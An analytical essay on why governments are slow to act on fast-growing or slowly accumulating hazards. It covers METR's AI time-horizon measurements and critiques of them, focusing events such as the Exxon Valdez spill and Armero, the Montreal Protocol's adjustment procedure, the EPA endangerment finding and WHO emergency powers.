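*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online experiments, run with Americans in mid-March 2020, that tested whether misperceiving exponential growth affected people's views on the pandemic. According to *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, participants learned the number of infections and the doubling time, then estimated how the number had changed in the preceding days and how it would change over the next 15. Most thought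 the growth was roughly linear. With a three-day doubling time, infections would increase 32-fold in 15 days. Some participants worked through the calculation in smaller steps, which reduced the error and made them more supportive of social distancing.

*What Makes Young People Think Positively About Social Distancing*, a survey of German students, found that 39 per cent strongly underestimated the number of cases in an example of exponential growth. The error is common, but it is less clear how much of any government's delay it caused, because ministers had modellers to do the arithmetic. The error may have had more effect on what ministers thought the public would accept.

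### How fast is AI improving?

The best-known measure of AI's growth comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It times skilled people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports each model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time.

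Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the calculation. METR's suite has 228 tasks, each with automatic scoring. Typically about four engineers attempt a task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For 29 per cent of the tasks it had no valid timings and used an expert's figure. If p is a model's chance of completing a task that takes people time t, METR fits the curve

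log[p / (1 − p)] = α − β log₂(t)

where α reflects the model's ability and β how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50 per cent horizon is 2^(α/β).

The horizon was about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 40 minutes for o1, released in December 2024. It reached about 3 hours with GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

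METR earlier estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. In January 2026 it released a version with more long tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models (METR, 2026). The new horizons mostly lay within the earlier margins of error, but the recent trend looked faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives METR's doubling times as 196 days for 2019 to 2025 and 131 days since 2023. An online analysis, *METR Time Horizons*, estimated that the horizon was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024.

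Which of these rates is used matters a great deal over the time it takes to pass a law. If the horizon doubles every four months, it doubles six times during a two-year legislative process, growing by a factor of 64. A horizon of 12 working hours would grow to 768 hours, or about 19 weeks of full-time work.

| Rate of growth | Doubling time | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trend for 2019–2025 | 196 days | 13-fold |
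| METR's trend since 2023 | 131 days (range 107 to 161) | 48-fold (range 23 to 114) |
| Four months | about 122 days | 64-fold |
| Tenfold a year | about 110 days | 100-fold |

The newest models are also the hardest to measure. METR's margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Lee therefore thought the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

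Uncertainty can also lead people to underestimate growth. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this already felt much too conservative. She had allowed for exponential growth, but probably at too slow a rate.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November 2026, adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models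 do worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Will the growth continue at the same rate?

The horizon may not keep doubling every few months. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises quickly and then levels off, to METR's figures. It proposes that the gains from larger models and more data had flattened, and that a new technique, training models to reason step by step, produced a second burst of growth that will also run out. This is a plausible account of the past, but the early part of an S-curve looks much like an exponential, so no one can tell from the data where the ceiling is until growth has slowed.

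The analysis that found tenfold yearly growth also forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the faster pace partly to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour succeeds. Companies could increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets, but they cannot keep up that pace for long once it is a large part.

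Nguyen and Fithian raise a different problem. They estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially, but their result means that equal numbers of doublings need not be equal amounts of progress.

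The history of CO₂ emissions is another reason to be careful with extrapolation. Between 1950 and 1973, fossil-fuel emissions doubled about every 15 years. At that pace, they would have grown almost ninefold between 1979 and 2026. They only roughly doubled, though that was still enough to do great harm.

AI's growth could also speed up if AI helps build better AI. METR spent 11 weeks investigating research at Anthropic, which makes Claude. It estimated that the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot easily settle the disagreement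 because METR's published report is heavily redacted.

### Why capability is not the same as hazard

A measured horizon can overstate what a model will do in real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* mainly objects that the tasks are unrealistic. A computer can score them all, none requires dealing with other people or AI agents, and few penalise mistakes or require using a limited resource sparingly. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that the tasks cover only software and that succeeding half the time is a low bar. METR also publishes an 80 per cent horizon, which is much shorter.

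Companies' own records support part of this criticism. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam used them to estimate that AI reached 80 per cent success only on research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating METR's trend gives a figure 33 times as long as OpenAI's. If AI improved as fast at real work as on the benchmark, that gap would be only about five doublings, or 20 months. But Naam argues that AI is improving much more slowly at real work and that the gap is widening.

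The evidence on speed is mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the task length they could manage at a success rate of about 23 per cent more than doubled in seven months. Naam's slower trend is for 80 per cent success. Both could be right if agents are getting better at long tasks faster than they are becoming reliable. The mix of tasks may also have changed as researchers learned what to give the agents.

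Even a perfect measure of capability would not measure danger. With COVID-19, twice as many infections meant roughly twice as many deaths, but nobody has a similar conversion from time horizons to harm. The danger from an AI system also depends on who can use it, what it has access to, how reliably it does what people intend and how well others can defend themselves. Wider use could therefore increase the danger without any change in capability, and better safeguards could reduce it even as capability grows.

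The danger may also rise in jumps. If a harmful project would take an expert three weeks, raising a model's horizon from one hour to eight may make little difference, while raising it from two weeks to four could make the project feasible.

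## Do disasters or accumulating evidence trigger action?

Disasters often prompt governments to act, but what governments then do usually depends on evidence and proposals that people had already prepared. Governments have sometimes acted on evidence alone, though less reliably. That unreliability matters most for slow hazards, because evidence may build up for decades without anyone feeling that they have to decide now.

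Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible event that draws public and political attention to a problem. In debates about AI, a "warning shot" is an event short of catastrophe that might prompt preventive action.

### Theories of political attention

In the late 1970s John Kingdon conducted 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. His book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three processes that run largely separately. People notice problems through statistics, complaints or a crisis. Specialists work on proposals, often for years before anyone wants them. Elections and shifts in the public mood change the politics. Big changes become likely when a problem, a proposal and a favourable political moment coincide. Kingdon called this a policy window. Windows close quickly, so someone has to connect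 the proposal to the problem in time.

In Kingdon's theory, evidence that builds slowly can get a problem noticed, but action also requires an available policy and favorable politics. A disaster or an election may create the opportunity to act. Kingdon thought that crises rarely prompted action alone and mostly reinforced a concern that people already had.

Germany's decision to give up nuclear power in 2011 fits his account closely. Germany had passed a law in 2002 to phase out its reactors, but Angela Merkel's government extended their lives only a few months before the accident at Fukushima in Japan began on 11 March. An important state election was due on 27 March. Within days of the accident, the government ordered the oldest reactors to shut down, and that summer parliament voted to close them all by 2022, although nobody had learned much about German reactors since the extension.

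Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), explain why policy stays the same for long periods and then changes suddenly. A small circle of officials, companies and experts usually controls an issue. New evidence reaches this circle first, and its members can dismiss it or make minor adjustments. Opponents break the circle's control by changing how the public sees the issue, or by taking it to a different court, agency or committee. Attention then attracts more attention. The theory predicts that slowly accumulating evidence will have little effect for years and then a large effect all at once, and that the final trigger may be small. The book's main example is American nuclear power, which had lost public support and most of its new orders before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident that is often blamed for its decline.

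In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described a cycle in which the public discovers a problem with alarm, expects a quick solution, learns what it would cost and loses interest. He pointed out that conditions are often worse before the public notices the problem than afterwards. On this view, slowly growing evidence is unlikely to hold attention for long, but laws and agencies created while the public is enthusiastic tend to last.

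### Which disasters change policy?

Most disasters don't lead to a famous law, so studying only the ones that did is misleading. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared four types of event in the United States: earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. His theory builds on Kingdon's. A focusing event can reveal a harm, mobilise people and open a window for policy change, according to the encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most such events change the leading issues in their field. What happens next depends on which groups are organised and on the kind of event. Slowly accumulating evidence does not have this effect by itself, but it can give those groups a case to make when an event comes.

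Earthquakes and hurricanes had different effects on Congress. Seismologists and engineers had organised around a federal programme, created in 1977, to reduce earthquake damage, and they had prevention measures to propose. No comparable group existed for hurricanes. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on Birkland's book, testimony at congressional hearings on hurricanes was mainly about disaster relief, whether or not the witness was discussing a particular storm. Testimony on earthquakes was also mainly about relief when witnesses discussed a particular earthquake, but otherwise it was mainly about the federal programme. This suggests that the experts mainly helped by keeping prevention on the agenda between disasters.

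Voters give politicians little reason to prepare for disasters. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that Americans rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about 15 dollars of later damage.

An organised group helps less if its opponents are equally organised. After Three Mile Island, critics of nuclear power said the reactor had nearly caused a catastrophe, while its supporters said the safety systems had worked. Little radiation had escaped, so there was no visible damage to settle the argument. The regulator tightened its rules, but Congress passed no sweeping reform.

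The damage from the *Exxon Valdez* was much harder to dispute. On 24 March 1989 the tanker struck a reef in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil, and television showed dying seabirds and otters. President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act on 18 August 1990. The act increased shipowners' liability, required double hulls on new tankers and made a large fund available to clean up spills.

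Congress had been debating a liability law for oil spills since the mid-1970s, but the House and Senate could not agree on whether it should override stricter state laws. In 1976 the *Argo Merchant* was wrecked off Massachusetts and spilled more than 7 million gallons of oil. The wreck helped to bring about new tanker safety rules two years later, but no liability law. In 1986 Congress created a clean-up fund without authorising anyone to spend it. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, supporters of overriding state law gave way, and nobody in either chamber voted against the final bill. The response delay was almost 17 months measured from the spill, or about 15 years measured from the first bills.

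In Colombia, officials had the evidence in time but failed to use it. The volcano Nevado del Ruiz began to show signs of unrest in late 1984. On 7 October 1985, geologists presented a preliminary hazard map that showed the town of Armero in the path of mudflows. Mudflows had covered the same ground in 1595 and 1845. Critics called the map alarmist. On the night of 13 November, 37 days after the map was presented, an eruption melted part of the volcano's ice cap. The resulting mudflow took more than two hours to reach Armero, and about 23,000 people died in the disaster. The geologist Barry Voight concluded in 1990 that the authorities had been unwilling to accept the consequences of an early evacuation or a false alarm.

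The deaths at Armero made later warnings more persuasive. In 1986 the United States set up a team to help other countries monitor dangerous volcanoes. In 1991 the team worked with Philippine scientists at Mount Pinatubo, and tens of thousands of people left before the main eruption. The evidence at Pinatubo was no more certain than the map of Armero had been, but officials now knew that ignoring such evidence could be deadly.

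The Indian Ocean tsunami of 26 December 2004 killed about 230,000 people. The waves took around two hours to reach Sri Lanka, long enough for a warning, but the Indian Ocean had no warning system. The Pacific had had an international system since 1965, also created after deadly tsunamis. In 1998 Smith Dharmasaroja, a Thai meteorologist, had warned that a tsunami could strike the coast around Phuket, but officials worried about tourism and did nothing. After 2004 governments could copy the Pacific system, and a basic version was running by mid-2006. Australia, India and Indonesia began to provide regional warnings in 2011.

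### Did the ozone hole bring about the Montreal Protocol?

The discovery of the ozone hole cannot have started the treaty process, since governments signed the Vienna Convention two months before Farman published his findings. Popular histories still often credit the treaty to the hole. Burgess (2015) writes in *Benchmarks* that attempts to regulate CFCs internationally "gained little traction" until scientists discovered it. In *How the World Mobilized to Shrink the Hole in the Ozone Layer*, Kuthunur (2025) reports that Pawan Bhartia, who presented NASA's first satellite image of the hole in 1985, recalled that policymakers needed little persuasion once they could see it.

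Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, gave the ozone hole a much smaller role in bringing about the Montreal Protocol. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, he told a Senate committee that during the talks most scientists considered the hole an anomaly that their models did not explain and that might have natural causes. Thirty years of measurements had shown no meaningful loss of ozone over the mid-latitudes, and the available readings of ultraviolet light at ground level had fallen. He described the treaty as preventive action based on theory, not a response to a harmful event.

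His deputy, Robert Reinstein, the alternate chief negotiator in Montreal, remembered it differently. In an oral history published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training, he called the discovery "one of the big events affecting the negotiations."

Both men were there, but neither is an ideal witness. Benedick was arguing that science can guide policy, which gave him a reason to play down public alarm. Reinstein also recalled a smaller loss of ozone over the North Pole, which scientists had not established in 1987, so he may have been including things he learned later. By his account, the two spent most of the final session in different rooms, where Benedick negotiated dates and percentages and Reinstein negotiated the rest of the text.

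Their accounts can be reconciled, because negotiators could leave the ozone hole out of their calculations and still know that voters at home had seen pictures of it. Physics Today makes a similar distinction, noting that the cause of the ozone losses was still in dispute but that the losses were "a vivid backdrop to the negotiations". The hole could influence the talks in this way because the science did not point to any particular limit. Parson (1997), in *International Environmental Negotiations*, describes the political scientist Karen Litfin's evidence against the idea that science drove the talks. Experts still disagreed, and any forecast of ozone loss depended on a guess about how fast CFC use would grow.

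In his 2003 history of the ozone treaties, Edward Parson gives more weight to scientific assessments. The most important one before the 1987 Montreal Protocol was *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, which took about 150 scientists from several countries more than a year. It gave governments, which had been citing rival national studies, a common account of what was known, but it did not explain the Antarctic ozone hole. Parson (2003), in *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons*, finds that scientists first determined what caused the hole in the year after the protocol, and that calls to eliminate CFCs completely then spread.

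The order of events supports Parson on the main point. The ozone hole probably made it harder for reluctant governments to refuse limits in 1987, but it is difficult to show that they would have refused without it. Its influence on the later phase-out is much clearer, and by then the hole was more than an alarming image because an assessment had identified its cause.

Public alarm also affected the pace. Patrick Szell, whose account of the talks Parson summarises, observed that supporters of strict controls pushed hardest when concern was high, and that governments did not reverse the measures when concern faded. Pushing at those times would make sense if public attention rises and falls as Downs described.

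Benedick thought the Antarctic ozone hole should also discourage anyone from relying on visible warnings. Chlorine over Antarctica had risen from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to about 2 with no apparent effect on ozone. Above that level, the ozone collapsed each spring. A government waiting for a visible sign would have seen none during most of the chlorine buildup.

### When evidence was enough

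The United States banned CFC sprays seven years before Farman reported the ozone hole. But cheap substitutes and consumer boycotts contributed to the ban along with the evidence, so Kingdon's three conditions for policy change were met without a crisis.

Folic acid is a better test because two countries had the same evidence and neither had a disaster. In 1991 a trial led by Britain's Medical Research Council reported that taking folic acid around conception prevented about 72 per cent of further cases among women who had already had a pregnancy affected by spina bifida or a similar defect. The United States required manufacturers to add folic acid to enriched flour from January 1998, and these defects became roughly a quarter less common.

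Britain had led the trial but took far longer than the United States to act on it. Expert committees recommended adding folic acid to flour in 2000 and again in 2006. Opponents worried that it could hide a lack of vitamin B12 in older people, and some disliked the idea of medicating everyone's bread. The British requirement to add folic acid takes effect in December 2026, 35 years after the trial, compared with less than seven in the United States.

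The British objections deserved an answer, but they can't explain all of the difference between the two countries, since American regulators had considered the same risk and limited the dose. More evidence did little to speed up the British decision. Each affected pregnancy was a private tragedy, so no single event made further delay embarrassing for a minister.

### Preparing for the last disaster

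Measures adopted after one disaster may fail in the next if it is different. The Indian Ocean warning system relies on detecting large earthquakes. On 22 December 2018, part of the volcano Anak Krakatau slid into the sea and caused a tsunami that killed more than 400 people in Indonesia. The system gave no warning because there had been no large earthquake. Indonesia had also expanded its network of tsunami buoys after 2004, but by 2012 the network had stopped working because of vandalism and lack of money. Buoys far out at sea might not have helped that night, but Downs would have predicted their neglect.

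A hurried remedy can also create a new danger. The *Titanic* sank in 1912 with too few lifeboats, and in 1915 Congress passed a law requiring ships to carry more. That July the owners of the *Eastland*, a passenger steamer that already tended to lean, added boats and rafts to its upper decks. Three weeks later the ship rolled over beside its dock in Chicago, and 844 people died. The historian George Hilton blamed the extra weight.

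Germany's nuclear closures may have caused more deaths, though less visibly. In 2019 the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that air pollution from the power stations that replaced the reactors, many of them coal-fired, caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year. The estimate depends on assumptions about what would have happened if the reactors had kept running. Many Germans had other reasons to oppose nuclear power, such as its waste, but a tsunami like the one that flooded Fukushima was never a serious threat to German reactors.

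Preparations based on the last disaster work much better when the next one resembles it, as Taiwan and South Korea found when COVID-19 followed SARS and MERS.

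## Do framework treaties and standing legal powers shorten the delay?

After SARS, Taiwan gave a command centre the powers it would need in the next epidemic, so Taiwan could restrict travel from Wuhan without waiting for a new law. Other governments have prepared similarly for evidence about slower hazards. If a law or treaty already authorises a body to act, that body only has to decide how to respond to a new finding. Otherwise, supporters of action have to draft, negotiate and pass a new law or treaty while opponents try to stop it.

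Standing authority is existing legal power that lets a body act on new evidence without new legislation. A framework treaty can do something similar between countries by settling procedures before they agree on limits. Both mainly shorten the time it takes to decide. They do less to help anyone recognise a hazard, and a body may choose not to use its power.

### How members tighten the ozone treaty

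The ozone framework took years to create. UNEP's governing council adopted a plan for research and monitoring in 1977 and decided in 1981 to draft a convention, according to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*. By 1985 the United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to ban CFC sprays, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity that would have left its factories room to grow. They could not agree, so the Vienna Convention set no limits on CFCs.

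Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 30 months after adopting the Vienna Convention. The convention process helped modestly, because governments had already asked UNEP to continue the talks and aim for a protocol in 1987, and had settled much of the text on research, meetings and disputes. The convention's legal procedures cannot explain the speed, since the convention took effect only in September 1988, a year after the protocol was signed. Governments had decided to draft a framework in 1981, six years before they agreed on binding limits.

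The protocol then gave its members a quick way to tighten those limits, called an adjustment:

1. Expert panels review the evidence at least every four years. UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, set up the first panels in 1988. Andersen and colleagues report that the panels accept only qualified experts and publish their findings without political censorship.
2. The secretariat sends any proposed adjustment to the members at least six months before the meeting that will consider it, according to the treaty text published by METI, Japan's economy ministry.
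3. The members try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide. Under the 1987 wording, that majority also had to account for at least half of the members' consumption of the chemicals.
4. The decision binds every member, including any that voted against it. It takes effect six months after formal notice unless the members choose another date, as the text from the UNEP Ozone Secretariat specifies.

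Because of the two six-month periods, an adjustment usually takes about a year to go from proposal to legal force. That is fast enough for chemicals that stay in the air for decades, but far too slow for an epidemic that doubles every three days.

Adjustments can change only how much, and how soon, members must cut chemicals that the treaty already controls. To add a new chemical, members have to agree on an amendment, which each country must ratify and which binds only those that do. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's timeline gives the dates for three meetings that agreed on both:

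| Meeting | Adjustments took effect | Amendment took effect |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | 1991 | 1992 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 1993 | 1994 |
| Montreal, 1997 | 1998 | 1999 |

The year's difference understates the delay, because an amendment at first covers only the countries that have ratified it. It took until 2014, 24 years after the London meeting, for every member to ratify the London Amendment and the three that followed it.

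The contrast is sharper in the decisions that followed two papers by the same team. In 2007 the team, led by the Dutch researcher Guus Velders, showed how much the ozone treaty had done to slow climate change. That year the treaty's members agreed to speed up the phase-out of HCFCs, which were temporary substitutes for CFCs, and the adjustment took effect in 2008. In 2009 the team published a paper on HFCs, another group of substitutes, which hardly harm ozone but strongly warm the climate. The treaty did not cover HFCs, so limiting them required an amendment, which the members agreed on in 2016 and which took effect in 2019. Andersen and colleagues credit the papers with motivating both decisions.

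One paper led to binding limits in about a year and the other in about ten. Only some of that difference is due to the procedure, because an easier one would not have settled whether an ozone treaty should cover gases that do not damage the ozone layer. Several governments doubted that it should, which is partly why the members spent seven of the ten years reaching agreement.

### The CFC-11 emissions

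In May 2018 the NOAA scientist Stephen Montzka and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that someone was probably making CFC-11 again, despite a worldwide ban since 2010. The amount in the air was still falling, but since 2012 only about half as fast as before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter.

The increase was hard to spot because old insulating foam still leaks CFC-11, and new production only slowed the decline in the gas's concentration in the atmosphere. A change in the winds that carry air between the hemispheres could have had a similar effect, and the scientists needed several years of readings to show that it could not explain all of the slowdown. Members' own reports did not help because illegal production goes unreported.

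Tracing the source was quicker. In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, said that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 to make foam. In 2019 another team used readings from stations in South Korea and Japan, and models of the wind, to attribute 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. China inspected factories and closed illegal plants. Global emissions in 2019 were about 18,000 tonnes lower than in 2018, and roughly back to their level before the rise.

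Recognising the problem therefore took more than five years, and reversing it took about one. The members had already agreed to the ban and only had to enforce it, which was easier than negotiating a limit on a new hazard and persuading China to accept it. The scientists were also lucky that the factories were near monitoring stations. Many other industrial regions had few stations nearby, and nobody has fully accounted for the rest of the increase.

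### Standing powers in American law

In August 1977 Congress added a clause on the ozone layer to the Clean Air Act. It required the EPA to regulate any substance or activity that the agency judged might reasonably be expected to affect the stratosphere and so endanger public health or welfare. As in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*, the 1976 case on leaded gasoline, the agency did not have to prove that harm had occurred.

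The EPA made little use of this power for a decade. In 1980 it announced that it was considering a cap on CFC production, but the Reagan administration let the plan lapse. The Natural Resources Defense Council sued in 1984, which led to a November 1987 deadline for the agency to decide whether more regulation was needed. American manufacturers now faced possible limits that would not apply to their foreign competitors, which probably made a treaty more attractive to them. In August 1988, eleven months after the signing in Montreal, the EPA used the clause to write the protocol's limits into American law without a new act of Congress.

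Congress had written no such clause for greenhouse gases. In 1999 environmental groups asked the EPA to limit these gases from new cars under its general power over air pollutants. The agency refused in 2003, and several states sued. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act, and that the EPA had to decide from the science whether they endanger people. In December 2009 the agency found that six of them do. This endangerment finding was the legal basis for the first national limits on greenhouse gases from cars, which the EPA issued in 2010.

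Going from petition to rule took eleven years, which is slow for a power that already existed, but Congress was even slower. In 2009 the House of Representatives passed a bill to cap national emissions, and the Senate never voted on it.

On 12 February 2026 the EPA repealed the endangerment finding and every federal greenhouse gas standard for vehicles, according to Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026). The agency had partly based its proposal on a report by five critics of mainstream climate science. WTTW News' *19 Years Ago, the Supreme Court Told EPA It Could Regulate Climate* (2026) explains that the final repeal relied on legal arguments instead. The EPA now says that the Clean Air Act gives it no power to set vehicle standards to address global climate change. It cites a 2022 Supreme Court decision that agencies need clear permission from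 Congress for rules of great economic and political importance, and a 2024 decision that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

The repeal took effect on 20 April. Seventeen health and environmental organisations and a coalition that includes 24 states have challenged it in the federal appeals court in Washington. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) points out that the Supreme Court has struck down some of the EPA's methods of cutting emissions but has never shown any interest in removing the finding, and that Congress has built on the EPA's authority in later laws. On 5 October a panel of judges refused to suspend the repeal while a group of young plaintiffs pursue their case, according to Lotshaw (2026), in *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Nix Of GHG Endangerment Finding*. Analysts quoted in Bloomberg Government's *EPA Endangerment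 Rollback Primed for Lengthy Legal Road Ahead* (2026) thought the dispute was almost certain to reach the Supreme Court. In September the EPA also repealed its greenhouse gas limits for power stations, and another coalition of states and cities has challenged that decision.

If the courts accept the EPA's argument, a later administration probably could not restore the vehicle standards by producing better evidence, and would have to persuade Congress to pass a law. The ozone clause was much less open to this kind of challenge because Congress had named the stratosphere in it.

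### The UN climate convention

The UN climate convention resembled the Vienna Convention in most respects. It had regular meetings, a secretariat and an expert panel, the IPCC, that was already at work. Yet the Kyoto Protocol came five years after the climate convention, twice the gap between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol, and global emissions kept rising afterwards.

The climate convention's rules for making decisions are weaker. The members have never agreed on a voting rule for most matters, partly because oil exporters objected to one in the 1990s, so they decide by consensus. At Copenhagen in 2009, a handful of governments stopped the conference from adopting an accord that the largest emitters had accepted. New targets under the Kyoto Protocol also needed ratification. In 2012 the members agreed on a second round of limits for 2013 to 2020, but the amendment did not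 take effect until 31 December 2020, the last day of that period.

Majority voting might have prevented some of these embarrassments, but it probably would not have produced fast cuts. Members of the ozone treaty have also generally settled their adjustments by consensus, although the threat of a vote may discourage countries from holding out. And a majority could not have forced the United States to cut its emissions, since any country can leave the convention. Governments expected limits on fossil fuels to be costly, and they chose procedures that could not impose those limits without their consent.

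### WHO's emergency powers

Nearly every country has accepted the International Health Regulations. They require governments to report outbreaks that might spread abroad, and they let WHO's director-general declare an international emergency. In 2020 he did so 30 days after Wuhan's first public report. No one had a comparable power in any of the slower cases. But the declaration only allowed WHO to make recommendations. Governments were free to ignore them, and most did little in February.

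Governments agreed on amendments to the International Health Regulations in June 2024, and these took effect for most countries in September 2025. They bind every country that does not reject them by a deadline, which avoids the long wait for ratification. The United States rejected them, and it left WHO in January 2026. The amendments add a new top level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and measures to improve access to money and medical supplies, but WHO's recommendations are still not binding.

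The Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an Ebola outbreak on 15 May 2026 (Bir and Taştan Sevinç, 2026, *WHO chief says Ebola outbreak in DR Congo remains 'public health emergency'*). Two days later, WHO declared an international emergency, though not a pandemic emergency, when laboratories had confirmed only eight cases in the country and two in Uganda. Its grounds included 80 suspected deaths and the high share of samples testing positive, which pointed to a much larger outbreak (WHO, 2026, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*). According to WHO (2026), this was the first time a director-general had declared an emergency before convening the expert committee. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him. In January 2020, by contrast, the declaration had waited a week for the committee to agree.

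The quick declaration did not stop the epidemic. By mid-August there were 5,021 confirmed cases, and the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that the virus had had "a big head start", according to Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak remains global health emergency as cases surge* (2026). By 17 November there were more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths (WHO, 2026). The virus had been spreading undetected before May in a province with heavy fighting, and there was no approved vaccine for this type of Ebola. Uganda, under the same declaration, had detected no new cases since 16 July. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee on the epidemic of Ebola* (2026) records the committee's praise for Uganda's rapid control of the disease. Uganda started with a few imported cases and a working health service, so the comparison is weak evidence of which government tried harder.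 It suggests that an early declaration helps much more where somebody can act on it.

The Pandemic Agreement is meant to fill some of the gaps that COVID-19 exposed. WHO's members adopted it in May 2025 but left its most disputed part, an annex on sharing pathogens and the products developed from them, for later. Wealthier countries want scientists everywhere to get data on new viruses quickly and freely. Poorer countries remember how long they waited for COVID-19 vaccines, and they want guarantees that they will receive a share of whatever companies make with their data. Some want to restrict the data to users who register and sign a contract, according to KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026). (Despite that headline, no country has signed the agreement.)

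The Vienna Convention also postponed the hardest question, but countries could sign and ratify it in the meantime. They cannot sign the Pandemic Agreement until they finish its annex (WHO, 2026). They missed their May 2026 deadline, and nine rounds of talks had failed to produce a text by November. They now hope to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

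### Would governments have acted quickly anyway?

Governments may create strong procedures only when they already intend to act. In that case, their willingness to act, rather than the procedures, would explain the speed of the response. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made a related argument in 1996, suggesting that countries mostly comply with treaties because most treaties require little more than the countries would have done anyway.

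The climate convention fits this explanation well, since reluctance could explain both its weak rules and its slow results. The ozone treaty fits it less well. Governments settled for a framework in 1985 because they disagreed about limits, yet two years later some of the countries that had opposed a spray ban accepted much wider controls. But governments already agreed in 1985 that the problem was worth a treaty, most producers were in a few rich countries, and substitutes were expected soon.

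The three ozone meetings that agreed on both adjustments and an amendment provide a fairer test. At each meeting, the same governments approved both measures in the same week, so they were about equally willing to act on each, yet the adjustments took effect a year sooner. The measures covered different chemicals, and governments may have been slower to ratify the amendments because some of the new limits were harder to meet. Still, a year is a reasonable estimate of the time the adjustment procedure saved for the first countries bound, and it saved far more for the countries that ratified last.

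Being easy to tighten may also have helped the treaty win agreement in 1987, though this effect is harder to measure. Governments could accept a weak first step because they knew they could strengthen it later, and reluctant ones might have refused a treaty that began with a complete phase-out. But a weak first step can also be a way to avoid a strong one, and the 1987 cuts would not have been enough by themselves.

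### The features that seem to matter

| | Ozone treaty | UN climate convention | International Health Regulations | US Clean Air Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can tighten binding limits without a new law or ratification | yes, for chemicals already covered | no | no, WHO can only recommend | yes, if courts agree that the act covers the hazard |
| Can decide over objections | yes, by two-thirds vote | rarely | yes, the director-general decides | yes, the EPA decides |
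| What forces a decision | regular expert reviews and yearly meetings | yearly meetings | nothing beyond reports of an outbreak | lawsuits and court deadlines |
| Check on what governments report | air measurements | some air and satellite measurements | unofficial reports, which WHO can ask governments to verify | lawsuits and public records |

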